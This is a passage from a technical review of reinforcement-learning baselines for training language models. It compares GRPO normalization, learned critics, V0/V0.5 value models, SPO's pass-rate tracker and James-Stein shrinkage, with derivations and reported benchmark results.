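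GRPO also divides by the length of the response, which makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes this division too. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both algorithms. Reasoning performance was similar, but wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. This supports removing the length term, but it is little evidence about the standard deviation because the researchers removed both terms together.

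*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size. The argument uses curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. A long step can overshoot where curvature is high, so a standard choice is to make the step inversely proportional to curvature. For a simplified policy with one correct answer per prompt, the paper proves that the curvature of a prompt's pass rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). Curvature is therefore low when p is near 0 or 1, and the steps for those prompts can be longer.

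This bound alone would favour dividing by the variance, but an update moves the policy to a point where the curvature may be higher. Ge and colleagues' bound for a whole neighbourhood of the current policy is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

They then prove that dividing by the standard deviation gives a better convergence bound if the standard deviation averages less than 3/8 over prompts and steps. This condition holds if pass rates stay below 0.17 or above 0.83, for example, but not if they all stay at 0.5. The proof assumes that gradients are exact, which leaves out the sampling noise that makes hard prompts difficult to learn from, and that the gradients of different prompts never conflict. These assumptions are suitable for studying convergence speed, but they exclude the cases where the choice of objective matters most.

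Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on easy and hard subsets of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without dividing by the group's spread. The two versions performed equally well for the first 100 steps.

| GSM8K subset | Training accuracy at step 300, with division | Without division | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 0.95 | about 0.92 | about 2 points |
| Hard | about 0.85 | about 0.78 | about 3 points |

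This comparison varies only the standard deviation, so it bears on the dispute more directly than Liu and colleagues' experiment. However, it measures accuracy during training, and the gap on the hard subset narrowed by more than half as training continued. Ge and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Bereket and Leskovec that removing the division can improve the calibration of a model's probabilities, with some loss of speed.

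The two arguments are compatible, since dividing by the group's spread changes the objective, as Liu and colleagues say, and can also speed up training. The change is a bias only if the average pass rate is the right objective. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another objective, but they compare the dispute to the choice between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

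### How prompts' log-odds move during training

A more direct test is to follow individual prompts. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, studied advantages of the form c(p)(r − b), where c(p) is the weight on a prompt and b, in their notation, is the baseline. They recorded each prompt's log-odds of success ℓ before and after a stretch of training and fitted

ℓ_after = shift + stretch × ℓ_before + noise

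The shift is a gain common to all prompts. In the Rasch model, training that raises ability and leaves difficulties unchanged produces a shift with a stretch of exactly 1. A stretch above 1 means easy prompts gained more than hard ones, so the gaps in difficulty between prompts widened.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base was trained on software engineering tasks with eight rollouts per prompt. Under Dr. GRPO, which has a weight of 1, the fitted stretch was 1.23, so two prompts that began 2 log-odds apart ended about 2.5 apart. Two weights that favour hard prompts, 1 − p and 1/p, kept the stretch at about 1 or slightly below. Hard prompts fell behind easy ones under Dr. GRPO, but they did not necessarily get worse, because Dr. GRPO also produced the largest shift.

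The sizes of the updates explain the stretch. If each prompt's log-odds were a separate parameter, it would move at speed c(p) p(1 − p), where c(p) is the prompt's weight and p its pass rate. With a weight of 1, this speed peaks at p = 0.5. Most of the tasks had pass rates below 0.5, so the easier ones were closer to the peak and moved faster. The formula predicted a stretch of 1.19 without any fitted parameters. It also implies that the log-odds objective, which has a weight of 1/(p(1 − p)), would move every prompt at the same speed. With GRPO's division, speeds should still differ between prompts, but less than with no division. Both are predictions, because Decugis and colleagues did not track prompts under either weight.

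The stretch affects how much a user gains from repeated attempts. The chance that all k attempts fail shrinks roughly as a power of k, and the exponent depends on how many prompts have pass rates near zero. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the exponent was 0.39 before training. Dr. GRPO lowered it to 0.34, so extra attempts helped less after training. The exponent fell to 0.37 with the weight 1/p and stayed at 0.39 with the weight 1 − p.

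Favouring hard prompts had mixed effects on accuracy. The percentage scores below compare Dr. GRPO with the weight 1 − p for two models that Decugis and colleagues trained on programming problems.

| Model and test | One attempt, Dr. GRPO → 1 − p | 100 attempts, Dr. GRPO → 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 → 40.3 | 62.5 → 66.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AIME 2024 | 37.9 → 41.8 | 81.4 → 77.9 |
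| CWM 32B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 62.0 → 61.2 | 83.7 → 82.9 |
| CWM 32B, AIME 2024 | 58.4 → 41.2 | 94.9 → 91.7 |

The smaller model improved at programming, but the larger one did not, and its single-attempt accuracy on mathematics fell by 17 points. Decugis and colleagues note that the signal from hard prompts comes from few successes, and that many of the prompts still unsolved late in training are faulty or too hard for the model. Their method, FADE, shifts emphasis toward easier prompts as the average pass rate rises. It did better than Dr. GRPO on LiveCodeBench for both models, although it also changes the balance between passes and failures when the policy's outputs become too uniform.

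Pass rates rose from 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks the policy had never trained on, and from 0.44 to 0.74 on tasks it had. Most of the improvement was therefore shared across tasks, although individual prompts still varied around the average gain. This also favours an item response model, which would explain shared improvement as a rise in a common ability.

### What would justify the log-odds scale?

The normalizer sets the scale for measuring progress. The raw pass rate is the natural scale if the goal is to answer as many prompts correctly as possible, with one attempt each, and the training prompts resemble those the model will be given later.

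The case for the arcsine scale is mainly statistical. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) identifies 2 arcsin √p as a variance-stabilizing transform, so sampling noise is about the same size across the scale. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) gives the noise variance of arcsin √p as 1/(4n) for n rollouts, whatever the pass rate p. For the log-odds, the variance is about 1/(np(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Equal noise is convenient for measurement, but it is not evidence that progress on a hard prompt is worth more.

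The log-odds scale looks like the natural choice for an item response model, because the average log-odds over a set of prompts is the policy's ability minus their average difficulty. Yet if the Rasch model held exactly, the choice of scale would hardly matter. Difficulties would be constant, so every prompt's gradient would be

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇θ

and all of them would point in the same direction. Any set of positive weights would then give the same update up to its length. The weights affect the direction only to the extent that prompts move separately from the shared ability, which is where the Rasch model fails. The model therefore cannot justify the log-odds objective by itself.

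A better justification would be that equal ratios of odds are equally valuable. On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 98% to 99%. This is reasonable when users can check answers and try again, since doubling a small pass rate halves the expected number of attempts, and when failures do serious harm, since going from 98% to 99% halves the failure rate. This justification also requires a low pass rate to reflect low ability. On a four-option question with a guessing floor of 0.25, a policy with no ability still has log-odds of about −1.1, so log(p / (1 − p)) no longer equals θ − b.

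The trainer would also need good estimates of low pass rates. Dividing by the variance of a group of eight gives a lone pass an advantage of 8, but the correct value when the true pass rate is 0.02 is 50. An item response model could estimate that pass rate from other prompts and earlier steps and supply the correct divisor. But one lucky pass, or one false success, would then have an advantage of 50. The larger weight multiplies signal and noise alike, so a hard prompt counts for more but its rollouts are no more informative. A comparison of all three divisors, with separately tuned learning rates, would settle the matter if the log-odds version improved results over many attempts without losing single-attempt accuracy.

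## Does a learned critic amount to a difficulty estimate?

GRPO discards its estimate of a prompt's difficulty after every update. A critic is a second network that keeps its weights between updates, so its estimates can draw on all earlier rollouts. In PPO, it usually starts as a copy of the policy with a new output layer that produces a single number. At the end of the prompt, that number is a difficulty estimate for the current policy. At later tokens, it also reflects how well the response is going, which a prompt-level item response model cannot estimate.

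### How PPO trains its critic

Let sₜ stand for the prompt plus all tokens of the response before token t. The critic's output V(sₜ) estimates the expected final reward if the policy continues from that point. When the verifier scores only finished responses, PPO with the settings common in reasoning tasks gives token t the advantage

Aₜ = r − V(sₜ)

The baseline V(sₜ) depends on part of the response but keeps the gradient unbiased. The policy samples token t after sₜ is fixed, so V(sₜ) is constant in the average over possible values of that token.

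After each batch, the trainer adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared error (V(sₜ) − r)² at every token, where the target r is the same 0 or 1 for the whole response. Because the mean minimizes the expected squared error, an ideal critic would output the pass rate p at the end of the prompt. In the Rasch model, p = σ(θ − b).

Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 0.4. Half the responses begin with a sound plan and pass 70% of the time, while the other half begin with a poor plan and pass 10% of the time. An ideal critic outputs 0.4 at the end of the prompt and 0.7 or 0.1 after the plan. A prompt-level model outputs 0.4 throughout. For tokens after the plan, the mean squared advantage is 0.24 with the prompt-level model and 0.15 with the critic.

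### Real critics miss most changes within a response

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics detect such changes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, stopped responses at intermediate points, and sampled several continuations from each point to estimate its true value. These estimates often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's output barely changed. *TPPO* (2026) reports a similar test that measured only the direction of change. The critic's output moved in the right direction 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, which is no better than chance.

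Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training loss. For a response of T tokens with critic outputs vₜ and average output v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − r)² = (v̄ − r)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the critic's outputs within the response, so for any single response, a constant output gives the lowest loss. Over many responses that share the same text up to a given token, the true value at that token still minimizes the loss. But two long responses almost never share the same text up to a late token, so the critic has to generalize from similar text. Neighbouring positions also have nearly identical inputs and produce nearly identical gradients, which pull their values together.

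Applying the loss at only three well-separated positions per response reduced the critic's error in tracking changes within a response. The error fell by 36% at the point 30% of the way through, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. Li and colleagues also report better policies with this change.

As PPO training went on, the critic's average output for a response became better at separating passes from failures, while the critic's output varied less within each response. A critic that only estimated prompt difficulty could show the same pattern, since easy prompts produce more passes. So ordinary PPO critics seem closer to difficulty estimates in practice than in theory.

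### Why critics lag behind the policy

With a Rasch model, a trainer could update all the baselines by changing the ability parameter θ. A PPO critic has no separate parameter for ability. Its only input is text, so its weights have to encode both the policy's ability and the difficulty of prompts. Whenever the policy improves, these weights become slightly out of date until training on further rollouts corrects them.

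In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this lag on checkpoints from three models trained with GRPO. One test measured how well a critic could tell prompts that a given checkpoint usually solved from those it usually failed. The score is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen solved prompt gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. The other test took one prompt and two checkpoints with different pass rates, and measured how well the critic could tell which checkpoint did better. The ranges below cover the three models.

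| Value model | Telling prompts apart for one checkpoint (AUC) | Telling checkpoints apart on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Critic updated at every step | 0.83–0.90 | 55–68% |
| Critic retrained from scratch at every step | 0.70–0.76 | 79–88% |
| V0 | 0.88–0.91 | 88–96% |

The continually updated critic had learned prompt difficulty well but tracked changes in the policy's ability poorly. Retraining it from scratch removed outdated information about the policy, but also useful information about the prompts. An item response model avoids this trade-off by storing ability and difficulty separately.

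Reading part of the response does not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues describe a 1.5B model and a 4B model that wrote nearly the same correct opening to a geometry problem with complex numbers. The 4B model then found the shortest distance to a circle with a simple geometric argument, while the 1.5B model switched to trigonometry and made errors. The same text can therefore have a high value for one policy and a low value for another.

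### EVPO: when is a critic worse than an average?

A lagging critic can add more noise than it removes. To detect this, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use *explained variance*, the share of the variance in rewards that the critic accounts for:

EV = 1 − Var(r − V) / Var(r)

They compare the critic with a plain average of rewards. Let P_A be the variance of the critic's errors, P_B the variance of the true values across states, and R the remaining randomness in the reward. Then

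EV = (P_B − P_A) / (P_B + R)

P_B is also the average's squared error, because the average ignores all differences between states. EV is therefore positive when the critic is a more accurate baseline than the average, and negative when it is less accurate.

Pan and colleagues take the idea of combining the critic and the average from the Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy estimates. The best mixture gives the average a weight of K = P_A / (P_A + P_B), called the Kalman gain, and the critic a weight of 1 − K. PPO corresponds to K = 0 and GRPO, apart from its division by the standard deviation, to K = 1. Trainers cannot compute K because they do not know the true values, but the sign of EV shows whether K is above or below one half. EVPO therefore uses the critic when EV is positive and the average otherwise.

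Whether estimating difficulty raises a critic's EV depends on which rollouts are used to calculate it. EVPO's published algorithm computes EV separately for each prompt. A critic that gave one fixed value per prompt would leave the variance of rewards within the group unchanged, so its EV would be exactly zero and EVPO would switch to the group mean. To raise EV under this algorithm, a critic needs information beyond prompt difficulty. In a preliminary experiment on the puzzle game Sokoban, Pan and colleagues instead computed EV on 128 rollouts pooled from a whole batch, where knowing which prompts are hard would raise it.

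Explained variance also fails to detect a critic that lags by the same amount on every prompt. Suppose the policy improves, and the pass rates of prompts A and B from the earlier example rise from 0.50 and 0.27 to 0.73 and 0.50. A critic that still outputs the old rates is 0.23 too low on both. A constant error doesn't affect variance, so over a batch of both prompts this critic has the same explained variance as a perfect one, about 0.06. Subtracting the batch's average advantage would remove the error in this case.

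Pan and colleagues tested EVPO on three multi-turn tasks and on competition mathematics. The figures are each method's best success rate (%) during training, on 32 validation problems with 16 attempts each.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
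| Mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

PPO clearly beat GRPO on the multi-turn tasks, where a single move can ruin an attempt, but not on mathematics. This fits the idea that a critic improves on a group mean mainly by tracking progress during an attempt, since the group mean already adjusts for difficulty.

Other experiments support the claim that a poor critic harms training. On Sokoban, EV stayed low for about the first 150 steps, and training went faster with the batch mean for the first 50 steps or with 200 steps of training the critic alone beforehand. On FrozenLake, adding noise to a trained critic steadily lowered the policy's success rate. Switching at zero worked best of five thresholds between −0.2 and 0.2.

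The guarantee that EVPO never has more variance than PPO or GRPO assumes that the trainer knows the sign of the true EV. In practice, EVPO estimates EV from one group of rollouts, and Pan and colleagues give no bound on how often a finite sample leads it to choose the wrong baseline. The estimate also uses the rewards of the rollouts being evaluated, so the chosen baseline is not strictly independent of them.

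### Reading the value from the policy itself

POISE, the internal-state method of Choi and colleagues, uses a linear regression instead of a second large network. The regression's inputs are activations from one layer of the policy, averaged over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, plus three measures of the policy's uncertainty about its tokens. For Qwen3-4B, this gives 5,123 inputs. The trainer refits the regression at every step on a buffer of recent rollouts. The inputs come from the current policy, so they change as it does, but no single input represents ability.

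Choi and colleagues trained the regression and a full-size critic on 4,096 examples for each of 20 combinations of policy and dataset. The regression's predictions correlated more strongly with measured pass rates in 18 of the 20. For Qwen3-4B, the regression's correlation was 0.87 on mathematics and 0.61 on programming, compared with 0.68 and 0.06 for the critic. However, the critic in this comparison received only the prompt, while the regression also received information from a response.

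That extra information accounts for much of the regression's accuracy. In a separate test on mathematics, activations from the prompt gave a correlation of 0.57, those from the reasoning gave 0.82, and all the inputs together gave 0.83. The response's length alone gave 0.49. So an attempt at a problem is much more informative about its difficulty than the problem statement is, even without the attempt's reward.

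Choi and colleagues sampled two rollouts per prompt and predicted each one's baseline from the other's internal states, which gave an average accuracy of 50.1% on seven mathematics competitions. When they used the rollout's own internal states instead, which biases the gradient, accuracy fell to 40.7%. A version that predicted the baseline from the prompt alone, with one rollout each for twice as many prompts, reached 47.5%.

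They also trained two models on a mixture of six domains and averaged their scores on 17 benchmarks. DAPO in this table is a variant of GRPO that skips uniform groups.

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |

The comparison with RLOO is the most informative because both methods used two rollouts per prompt and differed only in the baseline. RLOO used the other rollout's reward, while POISE used a prediction from that rollout's internal states and scored 1.7 and 1.6 points higher on the two models. POISE outscored PPO by less than one point on each model, so the stronger argument for POISE over PPO is that it needs no second large network.

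### V0: the policy's record as an input

V0 represents the policy's ability in the critic's input rather than in its weights. For each prediction, the input is a new prompt and a list of 256 other prompts, each marked with whether the current policy passed it. V0 is named after "state zero", the point before the response begins. It estimates only the pass rate from that point and does not track progress within a response.

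V0 first converts each prompt into a vector with a frozen text-embedding model. A small trained adapter then turns the vector into about 1,000 features. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, treats the 256 past results as labelled examples and predicts the probability that the policy will pass the new prompt. When the policy improves, the trainer replaces these results with recent ones and leaves V0's weights unchanged.

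Zhang and colleagues trained the adapter on records from about 247 checkpoints for each of three models. V0's high scores in the table of critics come from a setting in which it could have seen the same prompts during training. On new prompts, its AUC was between 0.69 and 0.71. The continually updated critic's AUC on new prompts was only 0.51 to 0.56, so most of its apparent skill had come from memorizing individual prompts.

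Zhang and colleagues used V0 to decide how many rollouts each prompt should get during GRPO training, not to supply the baseline. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 60.5% when every prompt got the same number of rollouts, 62.7% when pass rates from the previous epoch determined the number, and 64.7% when V0 did. More than half of V0's improvement over pass rates came from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 44.6% to 50.2%.

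### How V0 differs from a Rasch model

V0 and the Rasch model both predict a pass rate from a policy's record and a prompt, but V0 makes far fewer assumptions.

| | Rasch model | V0 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's ability | One number, θ | 256 past results |
| Prompt's difficulty | One fitted number, b | Features of the text |
| Combination | σ(θ − b) | Learned, with no fixed form |
| Order of prompts by difficulty | The same for every policy | Can differ between policies |
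| New prompt without results | No estimate of b | Immediate prediction |

Zhang and colleagues write the ideal value as a term that depends on the overall success rates of the policy and the prompt, plus a term for the interaction between policy and prompt. Unlike the Rasch model, which has no interaction term, V0 can follow uneven progress, such as gains in geometry but not in algebra, as long as the list of past results contains enough results from both subjects.

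This flexibility requires more data. In the Rasch model, 32 results on prompts with pass rates near 0.5 give an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.35 log-odds, and 256 results reduce this to 0.125. With 32 results, V0 chose the better of two checkpoints 77% of the time, but its AUC for separating prompts was only 0.54. The AUC rose to 0.71 with 256 results and 0.73 with 512. TabPFN also uses these results to learn which features make any prompt hard, so the AUC would rise similarly even if the same prompts were hard for every policy.

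Zhang and colleagues also identify a shortcut that V0 can fall into during training. If some policies are much stronger than others, a model can predict many outcomes correctly from the list of past results while ignoring the new prompt. They express this by splitting the information about an outcome Y that the prompt X and the context C, meaning the list of past results, provide together:

I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

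The term I(Y; C) is the information about Y in the policy's record alone, and I(Y; X | C) is the further information in the prompt. Krsteski and Meyer's equal-difficulty model also used only the first kind of information, and it ranked successes above failures fairly well from the agents' abilities alone.

To discourage the shortcut, Zhang and colleagues add a ranking loss. It takes a prompt that the policy passed and one that it failed, with the same list of past results, and trains V0 to give the passed prompt a higher score. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so anything that reflects the policy's overall strength cancels. The Rasch model has the same property. If a policy passes exactly one of prompts i and j, the probability that it passed i is

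σ((θ − bᵢ) − (θ − bⱼ)) = σ(bⱼ − bᵢ)

The ability θ drops out, so the comparison depends only on difficulty. V0's ranking loss is the negative logarithm of this expression, with V0's scores in place of θ − b.

The shortcut seems to be a mild problem in practice. With the usual cross-entropy loss alone, V0's AUC was 0.686, well above the 0.5 of a model that ignores the prompt. Adding the ranking loss raised it to 0.705. The ranking loss alone gave only 0.578, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Ignoring the prompt also doesn't minimize cross-entropy, because a model that correctly uses both the prompt and the policy's record has a lower loss than one that uses only the record.

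### V0.5: a prediction corrected by a few rollouts

An AUC of about 0.7 on new prompts leaves room for large errors. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, therefore treat V0's prediction as a starting estimate and correct it with a few rollouts. If V is the predicted pass rate and p̂ the mean of k rollouts, the baseline is

B = w p̂ + (1 − w) V

The paper scores failures as −1 instead of 0. Converted to pass rates, its formula for the weight simplifies to

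w = max(0, 1 − 1 / (4k (p̂ − V)²))

The term 1/(4k) is the largest variance that a mean of k pass/fail results can have. If the squared gap between the prediction and the rollout mean is no larger than this, V0.5 treats the gap as chance and uses the prediction alone. With four rollouts, it ignores gaps of up to 0.25.

Suppose V0 predicts a pass rate of 0.5. If one of four rollouts passes, the baseline stays at 0.5. If none passes, w is 0.75 and the baseline drops to 0.125. Unlike GRPO, V0.5 can learn from a uniform group, because the four failures each have a reward of 0, which is below the baseline of 0.125. V0.5 also samples more rollouts when the gap is large, up to 16 per prompt.

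The test is too lenient for very hard prompts because its tolerance is based on the noise at a pass rate of 0.5, and the group mean is much less noisy near 0. Suppose the true pass rate is 0.02 and V0 predicts 0.2. All four rollouts will almost always fail, but the gap of 0.2 between the prediction and the group mean of 0 is within the tolerance. V0.5 then keeps the prediction, samples no further rollouts, and gives each failure an advantage of −0.2 instead of −0.02 before any rescaling. On the log-odds scale, the prediction is off by 2.5 units.

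In experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, V0.5 learned faster than GRPO and DAPO with 16 rollouts per prompt. Zhang and colleagues also report final accuracy gains of more than 10% on some of six mathematics benchmarks. V0.5 with a fixed group of four or eight rollouts also beat GRPO with 16, but training failed to converge with one or two. With so few rollouts, p̂ can take only two or three values, and V0.5 often rejects a good prediction by chance.

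These gains do not come from the baseline alone. The researchers kept the number of rollouts per step constant, so V0.5's groups of four covered four times as many prompts as GRPO's groups of 16. Choi and colleagues found that spreading rollouts over more prompts reduces gradient noise by itself. The GRPO runs also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, which V0.5 did not use. A comparison with a leave-one-out mean on the same groups of four would isolate the value of V0's prediction.

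V0.5 also started with a value model that had already been trained for about 40 hours on 128 GPUs. The training records came from many models and included earlier GRPO runs of the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The results therefore show that records from previous runs can help a new run of a model already in those records, but the value model's predictions could be less accurate for a policy that isn't.

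## Can earlier results and other prompts sharpen the estimate?

V0.5 depends on a large value model that needs its own training. Simple arithmetic on rewards can also improve on the mean of a small group, using either stored rewards from the same prompt at earlier steps or rewards from other prompts in the same batch.

### A running count for each prompt

In *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO), Xu and Ding (2025) draw one rollout per prompt in each step and take the baseline from a pass-rate tracker that uses stored results. For each prompt, the tracker keeps a count of passes α and a count of failures β, and estimates the pass rate as α / (α + β). This estimate is the mean of a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability.

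Each time a prompt comes up, SPO does the following:

1. The policy produces a rollout, and the verifier gives it a reward r of 0 or 1.
2. The trainer subtracts the stored estimate from r to get the advantage.
3. The trainer multiplies both counts by a factor ρ below 1, so that older results lose weight.
4. The trainer adds r to α and 1 − r to β.

Because the advantage uses the estimate from before the update, the gradient stays unbiased.

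The factor ρ depends on how far the policy has moved since it last attempted the prompt:

ρ = 2^(−D / D_half)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which measures how differently they distribute probability over responses. D_half is the divergence at which old results would lose half their weight. However, Xu and Ding keep ρ between 0.875 and 0.96, so a single visit removes at most an eighth of the old counts.

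To give the tracker a starting point, the initial policy attempts every prompt eight times before training. If two attempts pass, the counts start at α = 2 and β = 6, and the estimate is 0.25. If the first rollout in training then passes, its advantage is 0.75. With ρ = 0.875, the counts become 2.75 and 5.25, and the estimate rises to 0.34.

If a prompt's pass rate stayed constant, the estimate would eventually be as precise as the mean of 15 rollouts when ρ = 0.875, or 49 when ρ = 0.96. A leave-one-out mean in a group of eight averages only seven rollouts.

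### SPO against GRPO

Xu and Ding used GRPO and SPO to train Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Both methods used 2,048 rollouts per step. GRPO sampled eight rollouts for each of 256 prompts, and SPO sampled one for each of 2,048 prompts. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| | Majority vote over 32 answers | Single answers |
|---|---|---|
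| Before training | 57.1 | 48.1 |
| GRPO | 60.4 | 55.7 |
| SPO | 63.8 | 56.0 |

SPO's headline gain of 3.4 points over GRPO is for majority voting, where a problem counts as solved if the most common of 32 answers is correct. SPO led on all five benchmarks by this measure. For single answers, which are closer to what training maximizes, the gain was only 0.3 points, and GRPO was ahead on AIME 2024 by 77.6 to 74.9.

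The compared methods also differ in more than their baselines. SPO covers eight times as many prompts per step, samples uncertain prompts more often, and standardizes advantages over the whole batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

In smaller experiments on AIME 2025, removing the tracker caused a severe drop in accuracy. SPO still subtracted the batch mean, which in effect became the baseline, so the result shows the value of estimating a separate baseline for each prompt. Starting without the initial rollouts made early training unstable and lowered the final score. SPO also beat A\*-PO, whose baseline stays fixed throughout training. This fits the idea that a baseline should follow the policy, but A\*-PO also has a different training objective.

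Using one rollout per prompt also saves time, because no rollout has to wait for the rest of its group. In a simulation of slow tool-using tasks, Xu and Ding found that SPO could collect a batch 4.35 times as fast as group sampling. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the tracker to training where results arrive out of order. It weights each result by the age of the policy that produced it, not by when it arrived. It also changes the standardization so that each response counts in proportion to its length, much like Hao and colleagues' length-weighted baseline.

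On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 0.8B model's average reward over training was 0.53 with SPO and 0.72 with SPO++. Most of this gain seems to come from the length weighting. In a ten-step experiment with three seeds, adding length weighting improved a combined learning score by 10.7 points (standard deviation 4.0). The other changes together, including the new dating of results, added 2.3 points (standard deviation 9.7), which is indistinguishable from no effect.

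### Why a stored pass rate goes stale

In testing terms, the tracker combines ability and difficulty into a single number. As with prompt A in the earlier example, this number becomes too low when the policy improves, and only new rollouts on the same prompt can correct it.

Faster forgetting doesn't solve this, because multiplying both counts by ρ leaves α / (α + β) unchanged. It only makes the estimate more responsive to the next result. The same is true of SPO++, because aging all of a prompt's results by the same amount leaves their relative weights unchanged.

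Suppose a prompt's true pass rate jumps from 0.50 to 0.73 and stays there. Each visit multiplies the tracker's average error by ρ, so halving the error takes about 5 visits with ρ = 0.875 and 17 with ρ = 0.96. If the dataset is eight times the size of a batch, a prompt comes up about once every eight steps, so 5 visits take about 40 steps.

Subtracting the batch's mean advantage helps because it raises all baselines when the policy does better than the tracker predicted. But it raises every prompt's predicted pass rate by the same amount, whereas in the Rasch model a gain in ability raises every prompt's log-odds of success by the same amount. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of three kinds of prompts, and ability rises by one unit.

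| Stored pass rate | True pass rate | Baseline after subtracting the mean advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.06 |

The medium prompt's baseline is still too low, and the easy prompt's baseline is higher than any possible pass rate, but the adjustment removes 63% of the squared error. It also cuts the increase in mean squared advantage caused by stale estimates from 18.5% to 6.8%. Staleness is therefore a smaller problem for SPO than would be expected from the tracker's lag alone. A model with a separate ability parameter could remove the remaining error by shifting every prompt's log-odds at once.

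### Pulling each prompt toward the batch mean

Using other prompts from the same batch avoids staleness, since all their rollouts come from the current policy. The simplest version is a batch-mean baseline, as in the algorithm REINFORCE++. It has little sampling noise but ignores differences in difficulty, and a group mean has the opposite weakness. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, combine the two:

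B = (1 − λ) p̂ + λm

Here p̂ is the mean of the prompt's other rollouts, m is the mean reward on the other prompts, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls noisy estimates toward a common value. The idea goes back to James and Stein, who showed that the separate sample means are not the most accurate estimates overall when there are three or more means to estimate at once.

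The best weight depends on two quantities. The *noise* is the average sampling variance of p̂, which is the mean of p(1 − p) over prompts divided by G − 1. The *spread* is the variance of the true pass rates across prompts. If the batch is large enough for m to have little noise of its own, the mean squared error of B is

(1 − λ)² × noise + λ² × spread

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

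λ = noise / (noise + spread)

For a batch of n prompts, Zeng and colleagues' exact result is this value times (n − 1)/n. At the best λ, the error is (1 − λ) times the noise, so when λ is 0.36, the error is 36% lower than that of the leave-one-out mean.

For example, suppose the pass rates in a batch have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their variance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.4 − 0.4² − 0.09 = 0.15. A batch-mean baseline has an error of 0.09 regardless of group size. The other errors are as follows.

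| Rollouts per prompt | Best λ | Error of leave-one-out mean | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.150 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

With four rollouts per prompt, a prompt whose other three rollouts all failed gets a baseline of 0.14 instead of 0. If one of the three passed, the baseline is 0.36 instead of 0.33. This is the same as adding 1.7 imaginary rollouts, with the batch's pass rate of 0.4, to each prompt's record. The same method could set the starting counts for SPO's tracker without any initial rollouts.

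*Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (Yu, Kothawade and colleagues, 2025) derives the rule from a statistical model in which each prompt's mean reward is a random draw from one population and each observed reward is that mean plus noise. The shrinkage formula then gives the best estimate of a prompt's mean, given its rewards. In testing terms, the model treats difficulties as draws from one population, much as marginal estimation treats abilities. All rollouts in a batch come from the same policy, so ability is constant and the prompts' mean rewards differ only because of difficulty.

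The rule minimizes the average error, but it can make individual baselines worse because it uses the same λ for every prompt, even though p̂ is much less noisy when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1. In the example with four rollouts, a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.02 gets an average baseline of 0.16, and the squared error is about three times that of the leave-one-out mean. At a pass rate of 0.5, shrinkage cuts the error by more than half.

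### Does shrinkage bias the gradient?

Pulling a baseline toward the batch mean makes it a biased estimate of the prompt's pass rate, but the gradient stays unbiased as long as the baseline excludes the reward of the rollout being evaluated. Zeng and colleagues exclude it by computing the mean p̂ only from the prompt's other rollouts, and m and λ only from other prompts. Yu and colleagues exclude it from both means but not from λ, so their gradient is only approximately unbiased.

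*EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the full group mean in its baseline, including the rollout being evaluated. As with GRPO, this mostly rescales the gradient. Each reward has weight (1 − λ)/G in its own baseline, and λ is the same for all prompts in a step, so the expected gradient shrinks by the same factor for every prompt. The reward also enters the global mean, but this effect fades as the number of past rewards grows.

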